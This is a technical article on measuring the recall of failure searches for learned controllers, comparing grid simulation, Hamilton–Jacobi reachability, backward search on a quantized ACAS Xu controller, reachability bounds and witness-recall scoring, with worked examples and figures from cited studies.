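# Measuring how much of a learned controller's true unsafe set a failure search finds

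## What recall measures and why it needs a known unsafe set

A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, that engineers obtain by training. Such controllers park cars, steer them by camera and keep simulated humanoids upright. To find out where a controller fails before deploying it, engineers commonly run a falsifier, a program that searches for failures in simulation. Researchers usually report how many failures the falsifier found, or how soon it found the first, but neither figure shows how many failing situations remain undiscovered. Recall is the share of all failing situations that the falsifier found, so it also shows what share it missed. Computing recall requires the full set of failing situations, which nobody has for most systems of practical interest.

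### The closed loop and its test inputs

A controller runs in a closed loop with the physical system. At each time step it reads the state, or a sensor measurement of it, and outputs an action that affects the next reading. A small steering error therefore changes every later reading, and a network that does well on isolated readings may still drive the system into an unsafe state. The simulation also has to include the surroundings. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a requirement that a car not hit pedestrians concerns both the car and the pedestrians.

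Testers also need an exact failure condition. The survey's example for two aircraft is a horizontal separation below 500 feet and a vertical separation below 100 feet at the same time. A simulation counts as a failure if the closed loop meets this condition before the time limit.

A test input is whatever determines one simulation, and it can be a starting state, a setting of scenario parameters or a disturbance sequence. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, vary the starting state. They start a simulated humanoid in slightly different poses, each given by 47 numbers, and its learned controller has to keep it upright for 300 steps. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, varied scenario parameters to test an automated valet parking system. These were the car's speed, a pedestrian's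 speed and when the pedestrian starts to walk. A disturbance sequence specifies the gust of wind, the sensor error or the behaviour of another driver at every step of the simulation.

The true unsafe set, U, contains all test inputs, within stated bounds, from which the closed loop reaches a failure. Sorokin's pedestrian, for example, walks at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, so a collision with a sprinting pedestrian lies outside U even if the danger is real. A failure region is one connected piece of U. According to the studies collected in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), failing inputs in ordinary software often cluster into such regions, though some programs fail only at tiny spots scattered over the whole input space.

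### How a falsifier searches

A falsifier repeatedly chooses a test input, simulates the run, scores how close it came to failure, and uses the score to choose the next input. The score is usually robustness, which is positive when the run met the requirement, negative when the run violated it, and close to zero for a near miss. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car with a conventional automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Each test input is ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6 within the window, a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout brings it to 120.2, a robustness of about −0.2, which violates the requirement. A pass/fail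 score would not have shown how close the first attempt came to a violation. Falsifiers differ mostly in how they choose the next input, which may be by simulated annealing, an evolutionary algorithm or, in this case, a large language model that receives the history of earlier attempts.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) applies the idea to disturbance sequences. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) casts the search as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. In each state, an agent picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a next state that depends only on the current state and the action. In AST, the state is that of the whole simulation, including the controller, and the actions are the disturbances, so the agent acts as the controller's opponent. Each disturbance x in state s has a probability density p(x | s), taken from a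 model of the environment, and the agent receives log p(x | s) for choosing it, so less likely disturbances bring a lower reward. The agent also receives a fixed bonus if the simulation ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't, for instance the closest approach between two aircraft. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the failing sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable one. AST looks for that sequence using reinforcement learning or tree search, which extends promising sequences while still trying neglected ones.

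Under this reward, once AST has found a failure, all further effort goes into making that failure more likely, as Lee and colleagues state. The reward gives no credit for finding a second failure region whose disturbances are less probable than those of the first. This design is reasonable because an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, and a long list of such collisions would help nobody. Low recall in AST would therefore not indicate a faulty implementation, but it would still matter to an engineer who treated the result as a survey of the controller's weaknesses.

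### Recall beside the usual measures

The definition is a simple ratio:

recall = size(found part of U) / size(U)

Size means area or volume when test inputs vary continuously, and the number of inputs when there are finitely many. In the continuous case, simulations yield only isolated points, which have no area, so the definition also needs a rule for how much of U to count as discovered for each failing point. The term "recall" comes from information retrieval, where it means the share of relevant documents that a query returns. Some related work on robustness testing already scores searches this way. *TESTNAV* (2026) describes a search for input corruptions that degrade a model badly while altering the input little, and plots the share of the best trade-offs recovered against the number of evaluations. On one problem, the area under that curve was 0.704, compared with 0.510 for random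 search. The score has the same form as recall here, although its target is a set of trade-offs rather than a controller's unsafe set.

An invented system has two state variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the possible starting states fill a square of area 1. There are no disturbances, and the starting state alone decides what happens. The controller fails from every point in a disc of area 0.030 and from every point in a strip 0.5 long and 0.002 wide, which has an area of 0.001. The disc and the strip do not touch, and every other starting state is safe. The disc could be a patch of states that training neglected. The strip could lie along the line where the controller switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, with a crash for starts almost exactly on the line.

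Suppose a falsifier reports 400 failures on this system. All 400 may lie in the disc, and many may be near-copies of one another. A search that also found the strip could report the same count. Xu and colleagues partly address this problem by counting only novel failures and by clustering the recorded behaviour of failing runs to see how many kinds each method produced. On three learned controllers, their method found 29, 22 and 79 per cent more novel failures than the strongest competing method, and it covered the most clusters at nearly every setting. This is good evidence that the failures it found were varied. But a kind of failure that no search triggered has no cluster, so missing it doesn't lower any method's coverage.

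A search can achieve a high failure rate, the share of simulations that end in failure, by repeatedly sampling where it already expects failures. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, call the failure rate the primary measure of falsification, but one of their experiments shows this weakness. They tested an invented function instead of a learned controller and gave it two separate square failure regions, so they knew the true failure set. Each search strategy had 90 evaluations, from which a statistical model mapped the failing inputs. A strategy that sampled where the model already predicted failure had a failure rate of 0.707, and its map agreed with the truth on 96.0 per cent of the input space. Plain exploration had a failure rate of only 0.044, but its map agreed on 98.0 per cent. Only about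 5 per cent of the space fails, so a map that marked everything safe would agree on about 95 per cent, and the strategy with the best failure rate improved on that by only about one percentage point.

The same team then tested a real neural network that detects runways in camera images, outside any closed loop. Of 999 evaluations, 571 were failures. The team could not report agreement with the truth this time because nobody knew the detector's true failure boundaries.

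The *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules of the field's yearly contest, whose benchmarks include neural-network controllers. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers report the number of runs that found a failure (the falsification rate) and the mean and median number of simulations that the successful runs needed. Tools typically stop at the first failure. On one requirement for a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, the language-model falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues succeeded with its first simulation in all ten runs, while the best tool of the 2025 contest needed 192 on average and uniform random sampling never succeeded. The falsifier's score is the best possible on these measures, but each run found only one point of U, and the score would be the same whether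 U were a tiny region around that point or a large part of the input space.

Comparisons of AST variants have used other measures, such as how likely the discovered failures are and how efficiently the search finds them. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning did better than tree search on both.

Measuring how evenly the simulations cover the input space does not show how well they cover the failures. Corso and colleagues review several such coverage measures, and spreading simulations evenly is sensible when nobody knows where the failures lie, as *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) also recommends. On the same two-square problem, with 999 evaluations, Moss and colleagues measured an input coverage of 0.774 for a regular grid and 0.643 for their adaptive method. Yet the adaptive method's map agreed almost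 completely with the truth, compared with 98.9 per cent agreement for the grid's.

None of these figures can stand in for recall. Two controllers can behave identically in every simulation in a search's log, yet the second can fail in a region the search never entered and where the first is safe. The failure count, failure rate, time to first failure and input coverage are the same for both, but recall is lower for the second because its unsafe set U is larger. Recall therefore cannot be calculated from the log alone. It can be estimated statistically when the test inputs are drawn at random, but such estimates rely on assumptions about the sampling, and a falsifier that steers towards failure violates the simplest of those assumptions.

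### Why U must come from outside the search

If several falsifiers all miss an unsafe region, pooling their failures leaves that region out of the reference set and makes every recall score too high. A falsifier scored only against its own failures automatically gets a recall of 100%.

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) gives an example of this at the level of whole systems. It tested four falsifiers on a set of control systems, most of them with learned controllers, and counted a system as falsifiable if any of the four made it fail. Each falsifier never succeeded on at least one falsifiable system. That finding is sound, because another falsifier had made the system fail. But it can only understate how much the falsifiers miss, because a system whose failures escaped all four would not have counted as falsifiable.

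Sorokin and colleagues therefore insist on computing the reference independently of the method under test. For their parking system, they laid a regular grid over the three scenario parameters, simulated every grid point and kept the ones that failed. The grid samples across the whole space regardless of the scores, so it does not share the falsifier's bias toward particular regions. It is still an approximation and can miss an unsafe region that fits between its points. Stricter methods compute U itself or prove bounds on it.

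Exact unsafe sets are available only for systems with few dimensions. Even a crude grid of ten values per dimension needs 100 simulations for the unit square, 1,000 for three scenario parameters, and 10²⁴ for the learned parking controller that Xu and colleagues tested, which takes 24 numbers per test input. A single simulation in this kind of testing can last tens of seconds. Disturbance sequences add at least one dimension per time step, so fifty steps with one number each already exceed the humanoid's 47 dimensions. Formal methods avoid simulating point by point, but they must account for every possible execution, and Corso and colleagues note that they often scale badly.

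Sorokin and colleagues expect that the reference set can't be obtained for larger systems, so they use their coverage score to compare search methods where the set is available and do not propose it as a general tool for testing larger systems. Recall has the same limitation. It can be used to evaluate a falsifier on a small system, but anyone who then runs that falsifier on a large one has to argue separately that the result carries over.

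## Computing the true unsafe set

### Simulating from every grid point

The most direct way to compute the true unsafe set U is to simulate from every point of a regular grid, as Sorokin and colleagues did for their parking system. Each failing point represents the grid cell around it, so the estimated size of U is the number of failing points multiplied by the size of a cell. The method works with any simulator and requires no knowledge of the controller's internals.

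The invented system has a disc of area 0.030 and a strip 0.5 long and 0.002 wide. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 simulations. About 300 of them start inside the disc, which is enough to measure its area to within a few per cent.

The strip is harder to measure. Suppose it runs parallel to one side of the square, at a position unrelated to the grid. The rows of grid points are 0.01 apart and the strip is 0.002 wide, so the grid misses it entirely with probability 0.8. Otherwise, one row falls inside it, about 50 points fail, and the estimated area is 0.005, five times the true value. Averaged over possible strip positions, the estimate equals the true area, but no single estimate is correct. A strip at an irregular angle would be easier to detect, because about ten grid points would fall inside it wherever it lay. But a controller that changes its behaviour at a fixed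 speed or heading could produce a strip aligned with an axis.

With a spacing of 0.002, at least one row always falls inside the strip. That takes 501 × 501 = 251,001 simulations, about 25 times as many as the coarse grid. At six seconds per simulation, the coarse grid takes 17 hours and the fine one 17 days. With three variables instead of two, the same refinement would multiply the number of simulations by about 125. Refining the grid only around failures already found takes far fewer simulations, but it only sharpens the edge of the disc and never finds a strip that the coarse grid missed.

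If the grid misses the strip, a falsifier that finds the whole disc and nothing else has a recall of 100 per cent measured against the grid, but its true recall is 0.030/0.031, or 97 per cent. The missing 3 per cent is an entire failure region with its own cause.

A test of surgical software had the same limit. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, simulated a robot that withdraws a needle from the eye through a fixed entry port. They do not describe its controller as learned. Two angles of the needle's shaft and its insertion depth determine each test input. The team divided the feasible inputs into 5,075 cells and ran one simulation in each, which gave a grid coverage of 100 per cent. Of these runs, 458 failed. They sorted failures by the path of the needle's tip up to the first violation. In the most common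 pattern, the tip went straight from inside the eye into forbidden tissue. In a rarer one, it left through the port and then entered the tissue from outside. The full grid produced only three of the seven patterns found across all their experiments.

Random sampling produced six patterns, although an average run visited only 52 per cent of the cells. A genetic algorithm, which evolves new test inputs from earlier ones, produced all seven while visiting less than 12 per cent. The comparison with the grid is uneven because each of these searches used 18,412 simulations in total, 3.6 times as many, and the genetic algorithm started with information about where earlier tests had failed. The patterns the grid missed are also rare. Random sampling found three of these four a total of ten times, so a random sample as small as the grid would have contained about three such runs. Still, the result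 supports Jiang and colleagues' explanation that different starts within one cell can behave differently, since the grid's single simulation per cell left most of each cell untested.

In their results, 9.0 per cent of the grid simulations failed but only 3.4 per cent of the random ones did, presumably because the two methods spread their points differently over the same inputs. Anyone who reports the size of U therefore has to state how the computation weights different parts of the input space.

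### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Simulating from every grid point repeats a lot of work, because a run from one state soon passes close to other grid points and then nearly duplicates the runs that start there. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, avoids this duplication by computing each state's outcome from the outcome of the state that follows it. It produces the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which the closed loop enters a given failure set within a time limit. When the test input is a starting state and nothing else varies, U is the part of the tube within the stated bounds.

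*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) applied the method to controllers that steer by camera. In the first case, a simulated Cessna has to taxi along the centreline of a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from the image of a camera on the right wing, and a simple fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The three state variables are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its position along the runway, and its heading. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline.

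The computation begins with a failure function l(x), which is zero or negative exactly when the state x is a failure. For the aircraft, 10 metres minus the distance from the centreline will do. The value function V is then the smallest value that l takes on the run that starts at x at time t and ends at the time limit T:

V(x, t) = min l(state at time τ), for τ between t and T

This is the same kind of closest-approach score that falsifiers use to rate single runs, computed for every state at once. It obeys a recursion, because the closest approach to failure happens either now or later in the run. If the closed loop moves from x to x′ in a short time Δ, then

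V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x′, t + Δ) }, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Suppose the aircraft is 7 metres from the centreline, 9 metres from it one step later, and 10.5 metres from it at the time limit. The last state has the value −0.5. The one before it has min{1, −0.5} = −0.5, and the first has min{3, −0.5} = −0.5. All three states are therefore unsafe, although only the last is a failure.

The computer starts at the time limit, where V equals l, and applies the recursion backward to all grid points, one time step after another. Since x′ rarely lands exactly on a grid point, its value has to come from the neighbouring points. As Δ shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman variational inequality:

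min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V } = 0

Here π(x) is the controller's action in state x, and f gives the resulting rate of change of the state. Chakraborty and Bansal solved this equation numerically with existing software. The unsafe set is the set of states where V ≤ 0 at the starting time, and its boundary is where V = 0.

Solving the equation is faster than simulating forward from each grid point because it requires the controller's action only once per point. For the aircraft, Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points, rendered the camera image at each point in a flight simulator, and ran the network on it. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. They estimated that the forward simulations would have taken 67.5 days.

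That estimate does not match the paper's count of about 100,000 starting states. At the paper's six seconds per simulation, 67.5 days corresponds to about 972,000 simulations. The grid has 1,030,301 points, so the smaller number is probably a slip. If it were correct, forward simulation would take about 7 days, and the method would be about 26 times faster instead of 250 times.

Their second case is a wheeled robot that crosses an office building using a camera and a learned network, with a conventional planner to smooth its path. Its five state variables are two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. The 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 grid has about 24 million points. The computation took 6.5 days, six of them for images and network calls. Extrapolating from ten runs, they estimated that forward simulation would take 11,000 days. With two more variables than the first case, the computation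 took days instead of hours, even though the grid was much coarser in each direction.

For this robot, Chakraborty and Bansal computed the states from which it reaches its goal without a collision, and counted all other states as unsafe. The unsafe set therefore includes any states from which the robot avoids collisions but never reaches its goal. A falsifier that looks only for collisions would miss these states, so it could not reach full recall. The reference computation and the falsifier need to use the same failure condition.

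Hamilton–Jacobi reachability saves time, but its resolution is still limited by the grid. The aircraft's grid has a point every 22 centimetres across the runway, every 1.5 metres along it and every 0.56 degrees of heading, and the computation doesn't sample the network between those points. In the invented system, this method would also miss the controller's behaviour in the strip if no point of the 101 × 101 grid fell there. Interpolation adds another error, because it smooths V across lines where the controller switches abruptly and V jumps. The computed tube, which Chakraborty and Bansal describe as an approximation, may be too large in some places and too small in others. An experimenter can gauge the error by simulating from a random sample of states and comparing the outcomes with the sign of V, or by repeating the computation on a finer grid.

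The state must also determine what the controller does. If the controller uses a camera, this is true only when the surroundings stay fixed, so Chakraborty and Bansal computed each tube for one runway at one time of day. The unsafe set changed when they moved the time from morning to 9 p.m. From one state 110 metres along the runway, the aircraft ran off the runway in the morning because the network confused a side marking with the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to cause this error, and the aircraft taxied safely. From another state, 190 metres along, the aircraft was safe in the morning but ran off the runway at night, when the centreline was poorly lit.

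Neither tube therefore contains all of this controller's failures. Making a grid finer does not cover the parameters it leaves out. Including the time of day would require a fourth grid variable and take roughly 6.5 hours for each time sampled. A recall study also has to let the falsifier vary exactly the parameters that the reference computation varies. If the falsifier can choose the time of day, some of the real failures it finds will lie outside the morning's unsafe set, and dividing by the size of that set gives a meaningless number.

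Even in a fixed environment, a controller may perceive the same state differently from one moment to the next. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* addresses this case.

The standard equation no longer applies directly in that work (2025), which instead uses a model of the closed loop that allows for perception errors.

### Searching backward from the failures of a rounded controller

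Both grid methods leave gaps between the grid points. Quantization closes these gaps by changing the controller to round each state to a finite grid before choosing an action. All states in a cell then produce the same action, so running the network once per cell gives the action for every state.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) applies this idea to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The system's designers first computed its advisories as a very large table, then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. Once a second, one of the networks issues one of five advisories: no turn, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The previous advisory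 and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude determine which network is active. A failure occurs when the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. Under these assumptions, the motion between two advisories is linear in the coordinates they chose, so a computer can reverse it exactly. They search backward from the failures because the failures occupy so little space. In horizontal position alone, the operating range covers almost 15,000 times the area of the 500-foot circle.

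1. Divide the failure set into small pieces by relative position, heading and the two speeds. Each piece also has a label for the latest advisory and for whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout or only at the end. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gives 1,267,200 pieces.
2. Take one piece and reverse the motion by one second under its latest advisory. The result is the set P of all states that this advisory would have carried into the piece.
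3. Check where in P the system would really have issued that advisory. The active network depends on the advisory before it, so try all five possibilities. For each, list the rounded states that overlap P, run the network on each of them, and keep those with the right output.
4. If one of these states lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, an encounter can start there and end in a failure. Report the piece as unsafe and stop.
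5. Otherwise, go back another second. If every rounded state gave the right advisory, continue with P as a whole. If not, cut P along the cell boundaries and continue with each part that gave it.
6. If no states remain on any branch, report the piece as safe.

The soundness theorem states that the rounded system is safe if the search reports every piece as safe. The proof is by contradiction. If some encounter ended in a failure, its final state would lie in one of the pieces, since the pieces cover the whole failure set. Its state one second earlier would lie in P, and in a cell where the network gives the right advisory, so step 3 would keep it. The same would hold for every earlier second back to the start of the encounter, where step 4 would report the piece as unsafe, contradicting the assumption that every piece was reported as safe.

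The completeness theorem concerns the original controller, without rounding. When the search finds a failure, Bak and Tran simulate the original system from one of the starting states it found. If the original system is safe from there, they halve one of the cell sizes and search again. According to the theorem, this ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real failure of the original one. The main argument applies when all the starting states in some small ball receive the same advisories and end in failure. Because the motion is reversible, it carries the ball to a region of the failure set with nonzero volume, and once the pieces are small enough, one of them fits inside that region. If there is no such ball, the proof relies on the finite precision of computer numbers, and the number of halvings could be impractically large.

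A proof that the rounded system is safe does not show that the original is safe. Bak and Tran call the backward search "exact with respect to the quantized system". The search reverses the motion without approximation and runs the network instead of bounding its output. The computed sets are slightly too large only because straight edges enclose the curved range of velocities in each piece, which admits speeds about 0.1 feet per second too high. But near a line where the original network changes its advisory, rounding can produce a different one, which changes the rest of the encounter. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, object that the rounding can alter the controller's behaviour and that the method does not handle controllers with continuous outputs.

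A recall study can avoid the first objection simply by running the falsifier on the rounded controller too, so that the computed set belongs to the same system the falsifier tests. The result then applies to a slightly altered controller, but that may not matter much for judging a falsifier.

The search must also change, because it stops at the first failing start in each piece. That is enough to refute a claim of safety, but it leaves most of U uncollected. Bak and Tran already describe a version that returns the set of failing starting states instead of a verdict. A recall study would store each such set, end that branch, and continue through the remaining cells and advisories until none are left. U is then the union of the stored sets. The same starting state can turn up repeatedly, because two aircraft can stay within 500 feet of each other for several seconds and so pass through several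 pieces, but it must count only once. The starting region also needs an outer limit. In their comparison with random simulation, Bak and Tran started encounters between 60,760 and 63,160 feet apart. The difference of 2,400 feet is the most that two aircraft, each at the top speed of 1,200 feet per second, can close in one second, so the same limit would suit a recall study.

The published run times give only a rough idea of how long this computation would take. Over the full range of speeds, the search found failures within about a minute, and the original system failed from the same starting states. When Bak and Tran restricted the controlled aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used smaller cells, the search proved the rounded system safe. It checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Every branch in that proof ended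 before reaching the start of an encounter. Where the system is unsafe, a complete search also has to follow the branches that do reach a start, and one failure that Bak and Tran found lasted 159 seconds, so each piece would probably take longer to check.

### When only bounds are available

Most methods for neural controllers enclose U instead of computing it exactly. Rober, Katz and colleagues explain why an exact answer is hard to get. The ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns every negative number into zero, so the input can't be recovered from an output of zero. The weight matrices often have no inverse either. One therefore can't simply trace a set of actions back through the network to the states that caused them.

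One way to bound the true unsafe set is to work forward through the network and find simple functions that lie above and below its output over a whole region of states. The controller's action must then lie between these bounds. An over-approximation contains every state from which at least one action within the bounds leads to failure, and an under-approximation contains only the states from which all of them do. For nonlinear systems, the method uses bounds on the motion in the same way.

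Each kind of set biases recall in a known direction. If F is the part of U that the falsifier found, I an under-approximation and O an over-approximation, then I lies inside U, U lies inside O, and

size(F) / size(O) ≤ recall ≤ size(F) / size(I)

Suppose a falsifier finds an area of 0.015 within the invented system's unsafe disc, which has an area of 0.031. Its true recall is 48 per cent. An over-approximation of area 0.040 gives a lower bound of 37.5 per cent, and an under-approximation of area 0.025 gives an upper bound of 60 per cent. Methods built for safety proofs usually supply only the over-approximation, because a proof must cover every unsafe state. Recall computed from it is therefore a lower bound on the true recall.

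The upper bound is valid only if F includes everything the falsifier found. If F includes only the failures inside I, which are certain, the result can fall below the true recall. For example, if I lay entirely within the disc, a falsifier that found only the strip would score zero, although its recall is about 3 per cent.

When two falsifiers run on the same system, their scores have the same denominator, so it cancels out of their ratio. Even a loose approximation of the unsafe set is therefore enough to tell that one found, say, twice as much as the other, but not how much they both missed.

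*A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) measures how loose such over-approximations are for a small neural controller on a system with two state variables. It defines the error as the area of the over-approximation minus the true area, divided by the true area. If the error is e, the lower bound on recall is the true recall divided by 1 + e. Dividing the possible earlier states into smaller parts reduced the error only to a certain limit, because loose bounds from the other time steps remained. Dividing the failure set as well brought it below that limit and cut the error almost tenfold for the same computing time.

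The "true area" in their main comparison is the area of the smallest upright rectangle around the true set, which they obtained by simulation. An error of zero therefore means that the estimate matches this rectangle, which can be far larger than the set itself. If the strip in the invented system lay at 45 degrees, the smallest upright rectangle around it would have an area of about 0.126, or 126 times the strip's area.

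Work from 2026 has tightened the bounds considerably, though *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still reports that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) start from the whole operating range and compute a box that must contain every state leading to failure. They then bound the motion and the network again over this box to get a smaller one, and repeat until the volume hardly shrinks. For a neural controller that steers an aircraft's orientation, a system with six state variables, the final box had a volume of 125, while an earlier method took longer to compute a box with a volume of 373,000. For the same falsifier, a recall score based on the older box would be almost 3,000 times lower. The true volume is unknown,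 so the new box may also be much too large.

Akinwande and colleagues compute outer sets of states that may reach a failure under some disturbance, and inner sets of states that must reach the goal under every disturbance. Because these sets concern different targets, they do not bound U from both sides. Without disturbances, "may" and "must" mean the same thing, so applying both algorithms to the failure set would give inner and outer bounds on U, but the published experiments do not include this.

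*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) handles recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, by representing the backward set as a hybrid zonotope. This compact description uses continuous and on/off variables and can cover many separate regions at once. Its size is roughly the size of the closed loop's description plus that of the target set. However, measuring recall requires the set's volume, which may take a lot of computation even when the description is short, because a set with b on/off variables can have up to 2ᵇ pieces.

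*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) comes closest to what a recall study needs, because its algorithm computes an inner and an outer set for the same target in one run. The algorithm works on networks built from Bernstein polynomials, whose values over an interval are easy to bound. It starts with the whole input space as one region and bounds the network's output over it. It discards a region if the bounds prove that no input there reaches the target, and accepts the region if they prove that every input does. Otherwise it splits the region where a split should narrow the bounds most. When the budget runs out, the inner set contains every input the algorithm has proved to reach the target, and the outer set contains every input it has not ruled out.

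The two ratios that Albool and Shoukry report give bounds on recall. Dividing the true recall by the inner ratio, size(I)/size(U), gives the upper bound, and multiplying it by the outer ratio, size(U)/size(O), gives the lower bound. On some small random networks with two inputs, where the true set came from a fine grid, the inner and outer ratios were at least 0.97 and 0.98, so a true recall of 50 per cent would lie between bounds of 49 and 52 per cent. The ratios were far worse on the largest image classifiers. In one case they were 0.018 and 0.508, which would give the same recall a lower bound of 25 per cent and no useful upper bound. Neither experiment involved a closed loop.

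Albool and Shoukry tested one learned controller in a closed loop, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The robot fell over in 8 of 50 runs, and they analysed five of the falls. For each, they replaced the simulator with a linear approximation along the recorded run and computed which nearby states lead to the same fall, up to 20 steps (one second) ahead. The guarantees apply to the linear approximation and not to the simulator, where the robot's contacts with the ground can change. Each computed set surrounds a fall that ordinary simulation had already produced, so the sets show how far known failures extend around the recorded runs but would not include a kind of fall that none of the 50 runs triggered.

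## Choosing a score for the part that was found

Testers who know the true unsafe set U still need a rule for how much of it to count as found for each failure. Counting failures requires no such rule, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that the number of error-revealing inputs is the most commonly used measure in its field. Unlike recall, however, a count has no upper limit to compare it with.

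Two imaginary searches on the invented system show how much the rule matters. The disc search finds 400 failures spread over the whole disc and none in the strip. The six-point search finds five failures bunched at the centre of the disc and one in the middle of the strip. The strip is more than 0.1 from the disc at its nearest point and about 0.4 from it on average. If the area close to each failure counts as found, the disc search has found an area of 0.030 out of 0.031, a volume recall of 97 per cent. The volume recall of the six-point search could take almost any value, depending on what "close" means.

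### Witness recall

The simplest rule counts a failing input as discovered if a found failure lies within a distance r of it. In practice, testers apply the rule to a reference set Z, such as the failing points of a grid. If A is the set of found failures, then

witness recall = (number of points in Z that have a point of A within distance r) / (number of points in Z)

Sorokin and colleagues call the nearby failure a witness. Near-copies of a failure add almost nothing to this score, so a search has to find failures that are spread out to score well. The score's weakness is that a tester can raise it for any search by choosing a larger r.

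With r = 0.02, the five bunched failures of the six-point search cover little more than one circle of radius 0.02, which has an area of 0.00126. The failure in the strip covers a piece 0.04 long and 0.002 wide, which has an area of 0.00008. Together these areas are about 4 per cent of U. With r = 0.1, the circles around the bunched failures cover the entire disc, whose radius is 0.098, and the failure in the strip covers an area of 0.0004. The six-point search now scores 0.0304/0.031, or 98 per cent, slightly better than the disc search, although it found six failures instead of 400.

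An r larger than the gap between two failure regions causes a worse error, because failures in one region then count as witnesses for points in the other. Testers can prevent this by requiring each point and its witness to lie in the same region.

Nabhan, Schoenauer and colleagues (2019) used witness recall in *Optimizing coverage of simulated driving scenarios for the autonomous vehicle*, calling it "discovery rate". They tested the control software of a self-driving car that follows another car in the same lane, but they do not describe this software as learned. Each test input consisted of five numbers: the other car's initial speed, how hard it accelerates, how hard it brakes, how long each of these phases lasts, and the initial distance between the cars. A run failed if the self-driving car strayed more than about 40 centimetres from the centre of its lane, braked hard enough to make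 a passenger uncomfortable, or came within two seconds of the car ahead.

Each simulation took about five minutes, so simulating a grid of 100,000 points, with ten values per input, would have taken almost a year. Nabhan and colleagues instead trained a neural network on 19,992 simulated scenarios and used its predictions in place of the simulator for both the grid and the search. The network classified 96.01 per cent of the test data correctly. It predicted failure at 46,722 of the grid points.

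Their search aims directly at spread. It starts from a small set of simulated scenarios that includes 30 failures. A cheaper statistical model, a random forest, learns from these which inputs are likely to fail. An evolutionary algorithm then looks for the input that is farthest from all known failures among those that the forest expects to fail. The search simulates this input, adds the result to the forest's training data, and repeats. As the known failures fill the space, the largest distance it can still achieve shrinks, and the search stops once that distance has repeatedly fallen to a chosen value. Nabhan and colleagues tried four stopping distances, with eleven runs each, and used the same distance as r when they scored the run:

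| Stopping distance and r | Mean number of simulations | Mean witness recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 721 | 94.99% |
| 0.25 | 1,161 | 93.62% |
| 0.20 | 2,180 | 91.48% |
| 0.15 | 6,186 | 89.22% |

The scores in the last column get worse as the search runs longer because the radius r shrinks, which makes the standard stricter. In five dimensions, a ball of radius 0.30 has 32 times the volume of a ball of radius 0.15, so each failure in the top row is credited with up to 32 times as much volume as one in the bottom row. Scoring all four sets of failures at the same r would have separated the effect of the longer search from that of the smaller radius.

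The experiment has no random-search baseline, and a rough calculation suggests that it needed one. A ball of radius 0.15 fills about 0.04 per cent of the input space. After 6,186 uniformly random simulations, a failing point surrounded only by other failing inputs would have about a 92 per cent chance of having a witness. Points at the edge of a failure region or of the input space would have a lower chance, so random search would probably score somewhat below 92 per cent. Still, it's unclear how much of the reported 89 per cent is due to the search method.

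Almost half the grid points fail, and many of these failures are probably obvious. At 60 to 110 kilometres per hour, a two-second gap is 33 to 61 metres, but the initial distance can be as short as 3.5 metres. If both cars start at about the same speed, a run that begins 20 metres apart has already failed. High recall on such a set is therefore weak evidence that the search can find small regions.

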